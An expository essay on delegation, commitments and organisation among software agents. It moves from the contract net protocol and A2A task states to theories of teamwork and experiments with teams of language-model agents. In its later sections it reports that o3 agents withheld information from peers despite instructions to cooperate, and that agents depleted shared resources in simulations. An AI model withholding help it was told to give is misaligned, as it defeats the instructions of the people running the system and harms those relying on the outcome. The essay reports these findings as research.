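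B can send interim reports, such as the translated warnings at 15:00, and then a final report with the whole text. B can also announce the terminology check as a separate task and become C's manager. If A no longer needs the notice, it sends a termination message, and B stops its own work and C's.

In Singh's terms, B's bid is a conditional commitment to translate if A awards the contract. The bid binds B, but A can still choose another agent or terminate the contract later. Smith's protocol has no message for a contractor to withdraw.

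Binding bids save messages but can produce bad schedules. Suppose B bids for A's notice and another client's brochure, and wins both. In Smith's system, B handles awards in the order they arrive. If the brochure comes first and keeps B busy until 17:30, and the notice takes an hour, A gets its translation at 18:30. Letting B refuse an award would prevent this but would require at least one extra message per contract. Smith also considered letting urgent tasks interrupt others, but had not settled how to choose which tasks could do so.

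If nobody bids, A can ask agents why. They may be busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. A should wait and announce the task again if they are busy, but should relax its requirements if they are all ineligible.

The contract net protocol assumes that agents follow it because their designers built them to. A selfish agent could bid for every job and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol so that the parties agree in advance on what a contractor must pay if it doesn't finish.

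### What a current protocol records

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that Google released in April 2025 for agents from different builders. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes version 1.0, which became final in March 2026. The protocol's designers assume that one agent cannot see another's tools, memory, model or plan, which is the situation Singh had in mind.

In A2A, each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. A reads the cards, picks B without a round of bidding, and sends it a message. This resembles the directed award, a shortcut in Smith's protocol that a manager can use when it already knows which agent it wants. The agent that receives the award either accepts it or refuses and gives a reason.

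B can reply to A's message at once or open a task. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), an agent opens a task when it expects the work to take some time, and gives the other agent an identifier to track the task's progress.

A task in version 1.0 is in one of nine states. Two are active ("submitted" and "working"), two are pauses in which B waits for input or authorisation, and four are final ("completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected"). The ninth is a placeholder for an unspecified state.

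| Stage | Contract Net | A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | The manager announces and idle agents bid | The delegator reads cards and picks an agent |
| Agreeing | A binding bid, then an award | No separate state for acceptance |
| Working | Ready, executing or suspended | Submitted, working, or paused for input or authorisation |
| Ending | Terminated | Completed, failed, canceled or rejected |

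None of the nine states means that B has promised anything. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines "submitted" as successfully submitted and acknowledged, and B can acknowledge a request without agreeing to a deadline. B can put a promise in the text of a message, but A and B must then agree on what that text commits B to.

"Completed" is also weaker than Singh's "discharged", because B marks the task as completed when it considers the work finished, whereas a commitment is discharged only when the promised result exists. If C then finds that a warning is missing, A can't send B a correction under the same task, because a message to a finished task produces an error. A has to open a new task, although on Singh's account B still owes what it originally promised.

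A also learns little from the states about why an agent stopped. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposal for reporting what agents are doing, describes "failed" as finishing with an error and "rejected" as the agent declining, for instance because the task is out of scope. A can't learn from either state that B found a better-paid job at 16:00. The proposal adds five states to A2A's, including "timed-out" and "delegated", which means B has passed on part of the work and is waiting for the result. A would then at least know that the translation now depends on a third agent.

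A2A is useful for tracking work, but the kind of agreement that Singh or the Rome group describes has to be built on top of it. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) remarked in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* that social commitments had still not caught on after more than a decade of research. Judging by A2A's task states, that had not changed much by 2026.

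### When an agent may drop a commitment

Between noon and 18:00, the manufacturer may withdraw the product, B's server may fail, or A may find an Italian notice that already exists. Jennings argues that commitments should be fairly stable but not irrevocable, and that agents need rules, which he calls "conventions", for reconsidering them. Each convention lists the circumstances in which an agent should reconsider and what it should then do.

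One of his examples suits agents that can't send many messages. An agent drops its commitment if it has achieved the goal, if the goal has become unattainable, or if the reason for pursuing it has gone. Whom it tells depends on what happened:

- If it has achieved the goal, it tells every agent whose work is related.
- If it has given up, it tells every agent that can't succeed without its work.
- If it has given up and messages are not overloading the network, it also tells agents that its work would merely have helped.

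If B gives up on the translation, it must therefore tell A and C, which needs the translation to do its check. B also tells an agent that wanted the translation only to improve its glossary, but only if there is capacity to spare.

The three reasons for dropping a commitment come from a theory of intention by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who made them part of the definition of commitment. Jennings separates a commitment from the rules for dropping it, so the same commitment can have different rules. For example, A could let B drop a routine translation whenever a better job comes along, but let it drop the safety notice only if the work becomes impossible.

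Without such rules, one agent's change of plan wastes the work of others. If B quietly gives up, C may keep its afternoon free for a text that never comes. The damage can spread if other agents have made promises that depend on B's work. When A finally learns of the problem and asks D to step in, D may have to delay another client, who then has to delay somebody else. The delegator can also cause harm. If A drops the notice after B has turned down a better job to help, B has given up that job for nothing.

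Agents that work as a team need stricter rules. Under Jennings's minimum rule for a joint commitment, a member that stops pursuing the shared goal, or stops pursuing it with this team, must tell all the others. They must then work out whether the rest of the team can still succeed. A fuller version, which Jennings used in a system for managing electricity transport, separates the goal from the plan. If B's server fails, the plan to have B translate the notice fails too, but the agents still have the goal of producing an Italian notice by 18:00. They first look for a new plan with the same members, then for a different team, and abandon the goal only if both searches fail.

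Reconsidering takes time that an agent could spend working. Jennings reports experiments from 1991 in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did best and those that reconsidered often did worst, with those that sometimes reconsidered in between. He still holds that more sophisticated rules for reconsidering become considerably more valuable when conditions change fast. Because the experiments tested how often agents reconsidered plans, they provide little evidence about how often an agent should reopen a promise that someone else relies on.

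Reporting every small change is wasteful too. In another system that Jennings describes, agents told one another only about significant deviations from their plans, because reports of minor ones could set off a chain of further changes. Which deviations are significant enough for B to report depends on A's alternatives. If B slips from 16:30 to 16:40, A has nothing to decide. But if A needs an hour to put together a rough version from its phrasebook, it must hear by 17:00 that B will fail. A rule that only requires B to tell A would allow a warning at 17:45, which would be too late for A to use.

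A should therefore agree with B on the reporting rule as well as the task. Jennings likewise points out that asking another agent for a result is not enough if one also needs to know when it is ready. With A2A, A can ask for the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have B send updates to an address that A has registered. The agents themselves must decide when B may give up and who besides A has to know.

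A rule of this kind doesn't help if B crashes, because B can't report its own crash. A can protect itself by asking for an interim report at 15:00 and treating silence as a failure. A would then have three hours to announce the task again, as Smith expected a manager to do when a contractor failed.

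## Building an organisation out of delegated and adopted goals

An organisation can grow out of the agreement that A and B have just made. B finds a helper for its part, the same agents work together on the next notice, and after a while the duties belong to positions instead of to particular agents. Researchers largely agree on this, but disagree about whether the members must also share an intention or whether enough links between pairs of agents will do.

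### How a plan spreads over several agents

B has promised an Italian text but lacks the list of approved terms, which C holds. B asks C for the list, and C agrees. B is now an adopter towards A and a delegator towards C. C has adopted B's goal of having the list, and may not know about A or the safety notice.

A depends on C for the list only because B needs C for the job A gave B. Castelfranchi warns that dependence doesn't pass along a chain automatically. If B needed C only for help with its accounts, A wouldn't depend on C. To find its indirect dependencies, A therefore has to know both who B's helpers are and what B needs them for.

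Adoption doesn't pass along the chain automatically either. C's adopted goal depends on what C believes about B, so if A cancels the notice, C has no reason to stop until B tells it.

Open delegation also divides knowledge of the plan among the agents. A plans to get an Italian text, have it checked and publish it. To produce the text, B plans to get the list, write a draft and compare it with last year's notice. C may have to ask the manufacturer for new part names before it can supply the list, but neither A nor B knows this. No agent has the complete plan, and none needs it as long as each delegator can say what result it wants.

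This saves A a lot of planning, but it can hide clashes. Suppose A has reserved C for the final check at 16:30, and B has asked C for an updated list at the same time. Both requests are reasonable, and only C can see that it can't meet both.

### From regular partners to roles

When another notice comes in the following week, A can go back to B and skip the search and most of the negotiation, because it already has a record of B's work and B knows A's format and deadlines. A will probably switch only for a clearly better translator. B may start to keep Mondays free because A's notices usually arrive then.

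Habit alone does not oblige B to translate the notices. If B takes other work one Monday, A does not get the translation it expected but has no claim on B, just as in weak delegation. The agents can fix this with a single agreement that covers all future notices. If the agreement binds whoever holds the post of translator, rather than naming B, it still applies after B leaves, and A can plan next month's notices without knowing who will translate them.

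Castelfranchi describes an organisation as a plan for making plans. It sets out in advance who does what when a familiar kind of problem comes up, and the members fill in the details each time. They don't have to know the whole plan or its purpose, or renegotiate their parts, and Castelfranchi sees this as one reason organisations are efficient.

He proposed organisational commitment to account for the structure of stable organisations. It extends social commitment from a single task to a role. When B becomes the organisation's translator, it commits to a class of tasks, most of which nobody has thought of yet. A's request for a particular notice then falls under a commitment B already has, so B isn't free to decline it. The class needs a boundary, however. If the role covers safety notices, B can refuse an advertising brochure, but the two agents may well disagree about whether a product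 recall letter counts as a safety notice.

### What belongs to the agent and what belongs to the role

An agent that takes a role doesn't stop having goals, powers and beliefs of its own. Castelfranchi asks how these relate to the goals, powers and assumptions that come with the role. For B, the differences might look like this:

| | B itself | B as translator |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Finish early and start another job | An accurate Italian text by the deadline |
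| Powers | Knows Italian | Can open the drafts folder and ask the checker for terms |
| Beliefs | Thinks the hazard is exaggerated | Must treat the English notice as correct |
| Dependence | Needs the fee | Needs the list of approved terms |

The two columns can conflict. B might soften a warning because it privately thinks the hazard is small, or use the drafts folder for its own purposes. Castelfranchi still wants designers to give role-players a lot of freedom, though he admits this is risky. He even wants designers to allow violations of requests and rules when the violations serve the organisation. For example, B might remove a telephone number that no longer works, despite a rule against altering the text. A designer can't easily permit this without also making the softened warning possible, because both depend on B's judgement of what the notice is for.

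Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, make the distinction between powers precise:

what the role requires ⊆ what the agent can do ⊆ what the agent can do in the role

The symbol ⊆ means "is included in". An agent can become translator only if it already knows Italian, and it may gain powers with the role, such as access to the drafts folder. If B leaves, it still knows Italian but should lose the access, so in a real system somebody must cancel its credentials.

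Dignum and Dignum treat goals much more simply. They assume that an agent in a role pursues the role's objectives, and they set aside its reasons for taking the role. This keeps the logic manageable but leaves out the conflict in the first row of the table.

### Delegation between roles

The logic describes an organisation by its agents, its roles, who plays which role, the results it wants and what it knows. Two relations determine who can delegate what:

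- dep(O, r, q) means that in organisation O, whoever plays role r can request or demand results from whoever plays role q.
- incharge(O, r, φ) means that role r must take the initiative to bring about the result φ.

Let play(a, r, O) mean that agent a plays role r, and let C_ar mean "a, in role r, is capable of bringing it about that". The power of delegation is then:

if dep(O, r, q) and incharge(O, r, φ) and play(a, r, O), then C_ar incharge(O, q, φ)

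In words, an agent can put another role in charge of a result if its own role is in charge of that result and has the right relation to the other role. A small structure for the safety notice could be:

| Role | Player | In charge of | Can delegate to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A | The published Italian notice and everything it requires | Translator, checker |
| Translator | B | The Italian text, including its terms | Checker |
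| Checker | C | The list of approved terms | Nobody |

The coordinator can put the translator in charge of the text, and the translator can put the checker in charge of the terms. The rule doesn't let the translator put the coordinator in charge of anything. It also doesn't let the coordinator have the translator reword the English original, because the coordinator isn't in charge of that document.

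Strict delegation requires B's consent, but the rule does not mention it. Organisational commitment can supply that consent, since B agreed to such requests when it took the role. The rule also does not guarantee that B will succeed. Dignum and Dignum distinguish between being capable of something, being in a position to do it, attempting it and bringing it about. The power of delegation establishes only the capability to put another role in charge.

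A designer can use the logic to look for gaps before any agent starts work. Dignum and Dignum call an organisation "well-defined" if some role has the initiative for every intended result, and "successful" if its agents together also have the necessary capabilities. A "good" organisation must also have a chain of delegation from the role in charge to agents that can do the work. If the only agent that knows Italian is in the marketing department, and no chain of delegation connects the coordinator to it, the organisation can be "successful" and still never produce an Italian notice.

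Their main example is the Dutch gas market. Before liberalisation, a monopolist was in charge of providing gas and could delegate to a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. Without the monopolist, the other three can still do everything they did before, but no role is in charge of providing gas and nobody can delegate to anybody. Dignum and Dignum repair the structure by putting all three remaining roles in charge of providing gas and letting each delegate to the others. They add that if the organisation doesn't know who can do what, it would probably find the right division of work only by exhaustive trial and error. The example illustrates how much an organisation can lose when one role disappears, but it doesn't test the logic against events in the real market. The safety notice would be in the same position if A left and nobody became coordinator.

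The logic also includes a duty to supervise. If a project leader delegates writing a piece of software to a programmer who then falls ill, the leader must take the task back and either do it or find somebody else to do it. The duty belongs to the role, so it applies to whoever is project leader at that point.

The formula for this duty covers less than the example, because it returns a task only after a failed attempt. It would not apply to a translator that accepts the job and never starts. The logic rules this case out by assuming that an agent whose role is in charge of a result will eventually attempt it or try to put another role in charge. This assumption sets no deadline, so the translator could satisfy it by starting after a notice was due at 18:00. Two agents that can delegate to each other could also pass a task back and forth forever and still satisfy the definition of initiative.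 Dignum and Dignum say that a richer version would *oblige* the role-player to act, and they leave combining the logic with a theory of obligations to later work.

### What holds joint activity together

In this logic, a team is an organisation in which any role that can delegate to another must also accept delegation from it. The definition leaves out what the members want for one another or for the group, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque thought was the essential part.

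*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, but nobody would call them a team. When drivers decide to travel as a convoy, the group behaves more like a single agent with its own beliefs, goals and intentions. Drivers in ordinary traffic also rely on one another to stop at red lights, so reliance between pairs doesn't explain the difference. According to *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), team members must know and care how the group effort as a whole is going.

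A team is surprisingly hard to define. Lecture slides by Peter Stone begin with two definitions that don't work. Under the weaker one, agents are a team if they mutually know that each intends to do its part. B could then discover that the notice is no longer needed, stop work and leave the others to carry on. The stronger one also requires this mutual knowledge to last until everybody mutually knows that the activity is over. But if B is the first to hear that the manufacturer has withdrawn the product, it can't sensibly go on intending to translate just because A and C haven't heard yet.

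The solution is an attitude called a weak achievement goal. A member has one towards a result if either of these holds:

- It wants the result.
- It believes that the team has already achieved the result, can't achieve it or no longer has a reason to, and it has the goal of letting the whole team know.

To be jointly committed, the members must mutually believe that they haven't yet achieved the result and mutually know that they all want it. They must also keep their weak achievement goals until they mutually believe that the effort is over. B can therefore stop translating as soon as it learns of the withdrawal, but it must still want A and C to find out. Jennings's rule turns this goal into an instruction by requiring a member who gives up to tell the others.

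SharedPlans, a rival theory, puts more weight on the plan and on help between partners. Grosz and Kraus (1996) revised it because the original model had three faults. It assumed that every group action divides directly into actions by single agents, so it was poorly suited to describing two agents working together on one part of a larger job. It left out an agent's commitment to the success of its partner's actions. It also dealt poorly with cases where agents begin a job before they know fully how to do it.

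The best reason to want something like SharedPlans is that it commits an agent to its partner's success. Suppose C has already supplied the list it promised B when it hears that the manufacturer has renamed a part. C's agreement with B requires nothing more, but if C is also committed to B's success, it has a reason to pass on the new name without being asked.

Castelfranchi thinks neither a group mind nor a shared one is necessary. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, he argues that joint activity is held together mainly by the members' social goals, meaning their goals about one another's minds and actions. A wants B to intend to translate, B wants A to have the text, and C wants B to have the list. Each of these goals belongs to an individual agent, although it is about another agent.

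The best evidence for this view is that organisations work even when their members know very little about the common purpose. C can supply the right terms without knowing about the safety notice. If cooperation required everyone to share the intention to publish it, much ordinary organised work wouldn't count as cooperation. Castelfranchi and Conte (1992), in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, also object to "hypercognitive" agents, which believe everything that follows from their beliefs and deal with each other under complete mutual knowledge, a standard that real agents rarely meet.

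SharedPlans can be defended against part of this criticism. Its revised version allows incomplete plans and lets the group contract out some actions, so C could supply the list as an outside contractor. But if C is a contractor, then delegation between two agents can support part of the work without a shared plan.

### When a partner silently drops out

Suppose B finds a better-paid job at 15:00, stops translating and tells nobody. On Castelfranchi's account, A keeps its claims on B, even if B only wanted the fee. C has kept its afternoon free to check the Italian text, but it agreed to do the check for A, so B has no commitment to C unless B and C made a separate agreement.

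A joint commitment would cover C, because each member must want the whole team to know if it gives up. A better-paid job isn't a permitted reason for giving up, unless the agents had made their goal conditional on B having no better offer. By leaving for the money, B shows that the joint commitment has ended or never existed. That is correct, but it doesn't help A much. The definition specifies what B would want if it were a proper team member, but A can't check what B wants. The definition also gives A no right to compensation.

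SharedPlans gives A and C a reason to discover the problem themselves. If both are committed to B's success, one of them may ask at 15:30 whether B needs anything, and get no answer. They can then treat the translation as an unfilled part of the plan and look for D. But checking on partners takes time, and A and C would do it only if they had this commitment.

For agents with different owners, commitments between pairs are safer because they don't rely on goodwill towards the group. A builder who writes all the agents can do better by giving each one the goal of keeping the team informed. The two approaches are compatible. Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2004) formalise social commitments and collective intentions in one framework, along with several versions of collective commitment, the attitude that leads a team to act. For the notice, B could commit to A to translate it, while all three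 agents also intend to publish it together. A would then have a claim on B, and C could expect a warning.

### Cooperation that no agent intends

Castelfranchi and Conte's larger point is that some cooperation doesn't depend on anybody's attitude towards the common result. They use the example of two vandals who want to destroy the same painting in a gallery. Neither can manage it while a guard is watching, so each depends on the other. They can cooperate in several ways:

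| Kind of cooperation | Who has the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody | The vandals arrive independently, and while the guard is stopping one, the other tears the painting |
| Intentional | Both vandals | They agree that one will distract the guard |
| "Out-designed" | A third agent | An owner of other works by the same painter gets each vandal to play a part, to make those works more valuable |
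| Functional | Nobody, but the effect keeps the behaviour going | Buyers and sellers improve the quality of goods without aiming to |

In the out-designed case, the vandals might not know each other or the final goal. Each typically adopts one of the organiser's goals in return for some benefit. Castelfranchi and Conte consider this structure typical of many organisations, where the designer assigns roles for a task that the role-players needn't understand.

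Nobody organises functional cooperation. Sellers want to sell and buyers want useful goods, so buyers avoid bad products and sellers of bad products lose business. The quality of goods rises, although nobody had that as a goal. Castelfranchi and Conte call an unintended effect a function only if it helps to reproduce the behaviour that caused it. Rising quality does this because sellers of better goods stay in business and go on selling. When one lion roars at another and frightens off a gazelle, the warning helps the gazelle only by accident, because the gazelle's escape does nothing to keep lions roaring.

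Similarly, if each client in a translation marketplace returns to the agent that served it best, careless translators could gradually lose work and the average translation improve, even though no client is trying to improve the marketplace. If the marketplace's owner introduced ratings for that purpose, the cooperation would be out-designed instead.

Delegation and adoption still explain each transaction, but not the overall improvement, because nobody delegated or adopted it as a goal. Castelfranchi and Conte think social roles also result from functional mechanisms, even though agents play them for personal reasons. The translator's post might be an example. A and B kept returning to each other because it was convenient, and a stable division of labour could have formed before anyone thought of creating one.

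However, a useful result doesn't establish a function unless one also finds the feedback that maintains it. The same kind of feedback can maintain bad results. If clients choose whoever answers fastest, for example, the marketplace may end up with quick translators that skip the check. Castelfranchi and Conte accept that not all emergent effects are useful to the agents involved.

### Teams of language-model agents

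Designers commonly organise language-model agents in one of two ways. In the first, a coordinating agent reads the request, divides it into tasks, sends each task to a worker with written instructions and combines the results. The workers may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. In the second, the agents are peers that write to a shared conversation or hand work directly to one another.

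The coordinator with workers is what Dignum and Dignum call a simple hierarchy, in which one manager role is responsible for all the organisation's objectives and can delegate to every other role. The workers' cooperation is largely out-designed, since the coordinator has the overall plan and a worker may see only its own task. This makes the plan easy to change, but a worker translating a warning cannot tell that another worker has just cut it from the English text. Peers are closer to a network, where every role is responsible for some of the objectives and can delegate to another role. They can notice more of one another's mistakes, but they can also pass a task around without any of them doing it.

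Both arrangements usually leave out much of the theory. A worker often starts as soon as it receives its instructions, without first accepting the task, so the coordinator has delegated the task without an agreement. Many systems also create workers for one task and then discard them, so the workers can't become regular partners, and whatever the coordinator learns about them has to go into stored notes or better instructions.

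A role in these systems is often little more than a paragraph of text. An instruction such as "Check the terminology" gives the worker a duty, but the designer sets its powers separately, through tools and permissions. The worker seldom has another job or an owner whose goals compete with the role, so Castelfranchi's conflict between personal and assigned goals is less pressing here than among agents that represent different people.

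Shared attitudes are the hardest part to supply. A shared conversation lets each peer read what the others have written, but it doesn't commit any of them to achieving the result or to telling the others when they stop. A designer can approximate a weak achievement goal by instructing each agent to tell all the others before it gives up, or when it finds that the task is finished or impossible. Since agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions, the program that runs them should also set a time limit for each task and return the task to the coordinator when time runs out.

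## Why agreements between agents do not regulate a large, changing system

A, B and C can settle most of their problems by writing to one another. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a large system also needs norms. After summarising Castelfranchi's account of delegation and adoption, they accept that goal adoption explains how cooperation can begin, but write that such mechanisms "do not by themselves provide scalable regulation in dynamic environments". Their argument is two sentences long and cites no sources. It leads into their main subject, how norms that emerge among AI agents could harm people who depend on the welfare state.

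Even if agreements are not enough to regulate a large, changing system, hierarchy, prices or reputation might make up for what they lack, instead of norms. It also matters why agreements are not enough, because several arguments could support that claim and some are much better than others.

### The number of pairs

A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In a hypothetical translation marketplace, agents try to prevent clashes by having every pair agree on when each may edit a shared glossary. Ten agents would need only 45 short agreements, but 1,000 agents would need 499,500. Each of the 1,000 would have to negotiate 999 times, and the next agent to join would add another 1,000 negotiations.

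The arithmetic is right, but the argument is weak by itself because most pairs of agents have no reason to deal with each other. If each of the 1,000 agents has agreements with 20 others, the marketplace has 10,000 agreements, about 2% of the possible pairs. If newcomers also have about 20 partners each, the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The number of pairs matters mainly for problems that can arise between any two agents, such as edits to the glossary.

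Experiments do show coordination growing faster than the team, at least in small teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of language model, task and team structure, with the same tools and the same total computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program simply joins together, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate as peers, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and contact between peers. The number of reasoning turns, T, roughly followed

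T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, a team of six needs about 69 turns, or 11.5 per agent, and a team of ten needs about 157, or 15.7 per agent. The total grows faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs of agents, which triples from 15 to 45.

Both totals are extrapolations, and the formula combines teams with very different structures. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and debating teams 26.1, about 2.3 times as many. The formula predicts about the same increase when a team grows from six agents to ten. The way agents communicate therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of agents.

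A team's performance depends even more on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research news, company filings and operations separately, teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a crafting game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent.

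In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in web application development, where the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose.

These results support the argument from number for agents that work together on one job, but they provide little evidence about a marketplace where 1,000 agents do 500 separate jobs.

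### Long chains and lost accountability

A request can lose part of its meaning each time one agent passes it to another. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each handover preserves what agent A wanted with probability 0.95. If the handovers are independent, all ten in a chain preserve it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A then has about a 40% chance of getting something it did not want, even if every agent in the chain does exactly what its neighbour asked.

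If a check at each handover catches four out of five errors, the chance that the request survives one handover rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the chance that it survives ten rises to about 0.90.

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. A later agent may notice and repair an earlier mistake, making the chain safer than the formula suggests. But if all the agents run on the same model, a checker may misread the request the same way as the agent it checks, and would then catch far fewer than four errors out of five.

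Kim and colleagues measured "error amplification", which is 1 for a single agent. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams whose orchestrator checked results before combining them. These figures are not error rates but estimates, taken from the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A second measure, which compares the share of tasks that failed, was only about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. Each independent agent sent its output straight to the program that joined the outputs, so these agents did not form a chain. The comparison is decent evidence that checks matter, but it barely tests long chains.

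It also suggests that checks add many turns. Teams with an orchestrator needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent (27.7 compared with 7.2), and on average they succeeded no more often (46.3% compared with 46.6%).

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure by closely analyzing 150 records of runs, then applied this list to more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks. Faults in the system's design made up 44.2% of the failures, breakdowns between agents 32.3%, and poor or missing verification 23.5%.

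Breakdowns between agents and poor verification together account for 55.8% of the failures, which fits the argument from chains. However, design faults are the largest single group, and a designer could in principle fix many of them without changing how the agents regulate one another.

Long chains also make it hard to tell who should answer for a failure. In another invented example, A publishes a notice with the wrong telephone number. A had an agreement with B, B with C, and C with D, which took the number from an old list. B delivered on time, C supplied the text that B ordered, and D used the list that C named. Each can show that it kept its agreement, and none has a record of the whole chain. Writing in 2000 about social order among agents, Castelfranchi remarked that nobody entirely knows who delegated what to whom. A can still complain to B, and B to C, but if C has left the system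 by then, the complaint goes no further.

Two simple measures would partly remedy this. If each agent passes on A's original request with the task, D can compare its work with what A wanted, not just with C's version. A signed log of each handover would also let A trace the wrong number to D. But these measures work only if every agent in the chain complies, including those with which A has no agreement.

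### When the reason for helping disappears

Adoption is conditional on the adopter's motives, and in a large system one event can remove many agents' motives at once.

Suppose 200 translators earn 5 per notice and each may withdraw with an hour's warning. A new client offers 8, and 150 translators withdraw the same afternoon. Each follows the reconsideration rule it agreed with its client, but 150 notices do not appear. A client that loses its translator can normally find another, but not when 149 others are looking too.

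Goal adoption also requires another agent that has the goal. Agents that have not joined yet cannot ask anyone to correct an error in the shared glossary that will mislead them. A benevolent translator might fix the error anyway, but it has not agreed with anyone to do so.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) suggests that agents can lack a motive to help even when they lose nothing by helping. In its experiment, ten copies of a language model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. The sender neither lost nor gained anything by sending a piece. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative program, and teams of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many.

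Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When software answered all requests, o3's teams reached 95%, so they could do the tasks. When software made all the requests and o3 answered them, the teams reached only 15%, which is good evidence that o3 withheld information.

The evidence is less clear for the smaller o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. It may have been unable to handle so many automatic requests.

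A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that withheld information. This fits the argument from conditional adoption, because a general instruction to cooperate had not reliably motivated the agents to help each time. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini's result suggests that a builder could solve much of the problem by choosing a different model.

### Agents outside the agreement

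Agreements can do harm even when everybody keeps them. In a hypothetical example, 20 agents share a server and form ten pairs. Each pair agrees to run several copies of its jobs at once to get results sooner. Each agreement is worth 3 to each partner, but it slows the server and leaves each of the other 18 agents 0.5 worse off. Every agent gains 3 from its own agreement and loses 4.5 from the other nine, so it is 1.5 worse off than if nobody had made an agreement.

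No pair can escape this by itself. If two partners give up their deal while the others continue, each loses 4.5 instead of 1.5. Finding more reliable partners or writing clearer terms would not help either, because such deals would only become easier to make and keep.

This is the best argument for the claim, and it applies even to a small system that never changes. The 20 agents could all sign one agreement against running extra copies. With 1,000 agents this would be much harder, because each would do best by staying out while the others signed. An agent that joined later would also not have signed the agreement.

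Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention a real case of this kind of harm in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Programs competing to download training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. No agreement between such a program and the company running it would have protected the sites.

Experiments with shared resources come closest to testing this argument. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what everyone took, and talk freely. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake forever, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

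Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs (8 out of 15), and most models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and most of the talk was negotiation, which counts in favour of agreements. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions, which may be less of a problem for later models.

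*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Four copies of the same model each had to keep their own electricity supply running and could draw on a shared reserve that partly refilled itself. They could not communicate or see what the others took. All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed the fastest rate at which it could refill. When demand was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 1.21 times the rate, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents' own supply then suffered.

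An agent can cut its demand in this simulation, so the depletion was avoidable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four agents would have sustained the reserve. So would four agents that each maximised only their own service, as long as they gave enough weight to later rounds. Short-sightedness therefore explains the result better than conflict of interest does, and agents that planned further ahead might have preserved the reserve without agreements or norms. The agents had no way to make agreements, so the experiment shows how separate decisions can damage a shared resource but does not test whether agreements would have prevented the damage.

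Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They instructed three models to be either selfish or concerned for the group, then had them write strategies for three games and turn the strategies into programs. The programs were anonymous and could not communicate. In the simulation, 512 users tended to copy the models and instructions that earned more. The table shows welfare at the end, on a scale from 0% for the lowest total reward possible in the game to 100% for the highest.

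| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double and everyone shares them equally | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk: everyone loses a benefit unless half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool: heavy use depletes a stock | 91% | 15% |

The drop supports the arguments about group size and about strangers, but the larger groups also faced a harder problem. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 2/n, where n is the size of the group. This is 0.50 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles.

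When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were instructed to write strategies that favour the group, groups using only those strategies achieved high welfare in the common pool game at every size tested, up to 256. A large population can apparently maintain a shared resource without agreements if its members are already inclined to do so. But in the simulation, selfish strategies earned more and spread.

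### Turnover and strangers

The invented marketplace has 1,000 agents and 10,000 two-party agreements. If a random 5% of the agents leave each day and new ones replace them, the probability that an agreement keeps both its parties for the day is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. So 9.75% of the agreements, or 975, lose at least one party every day. After a week, only about 49% of the original agreements still have both original parties.

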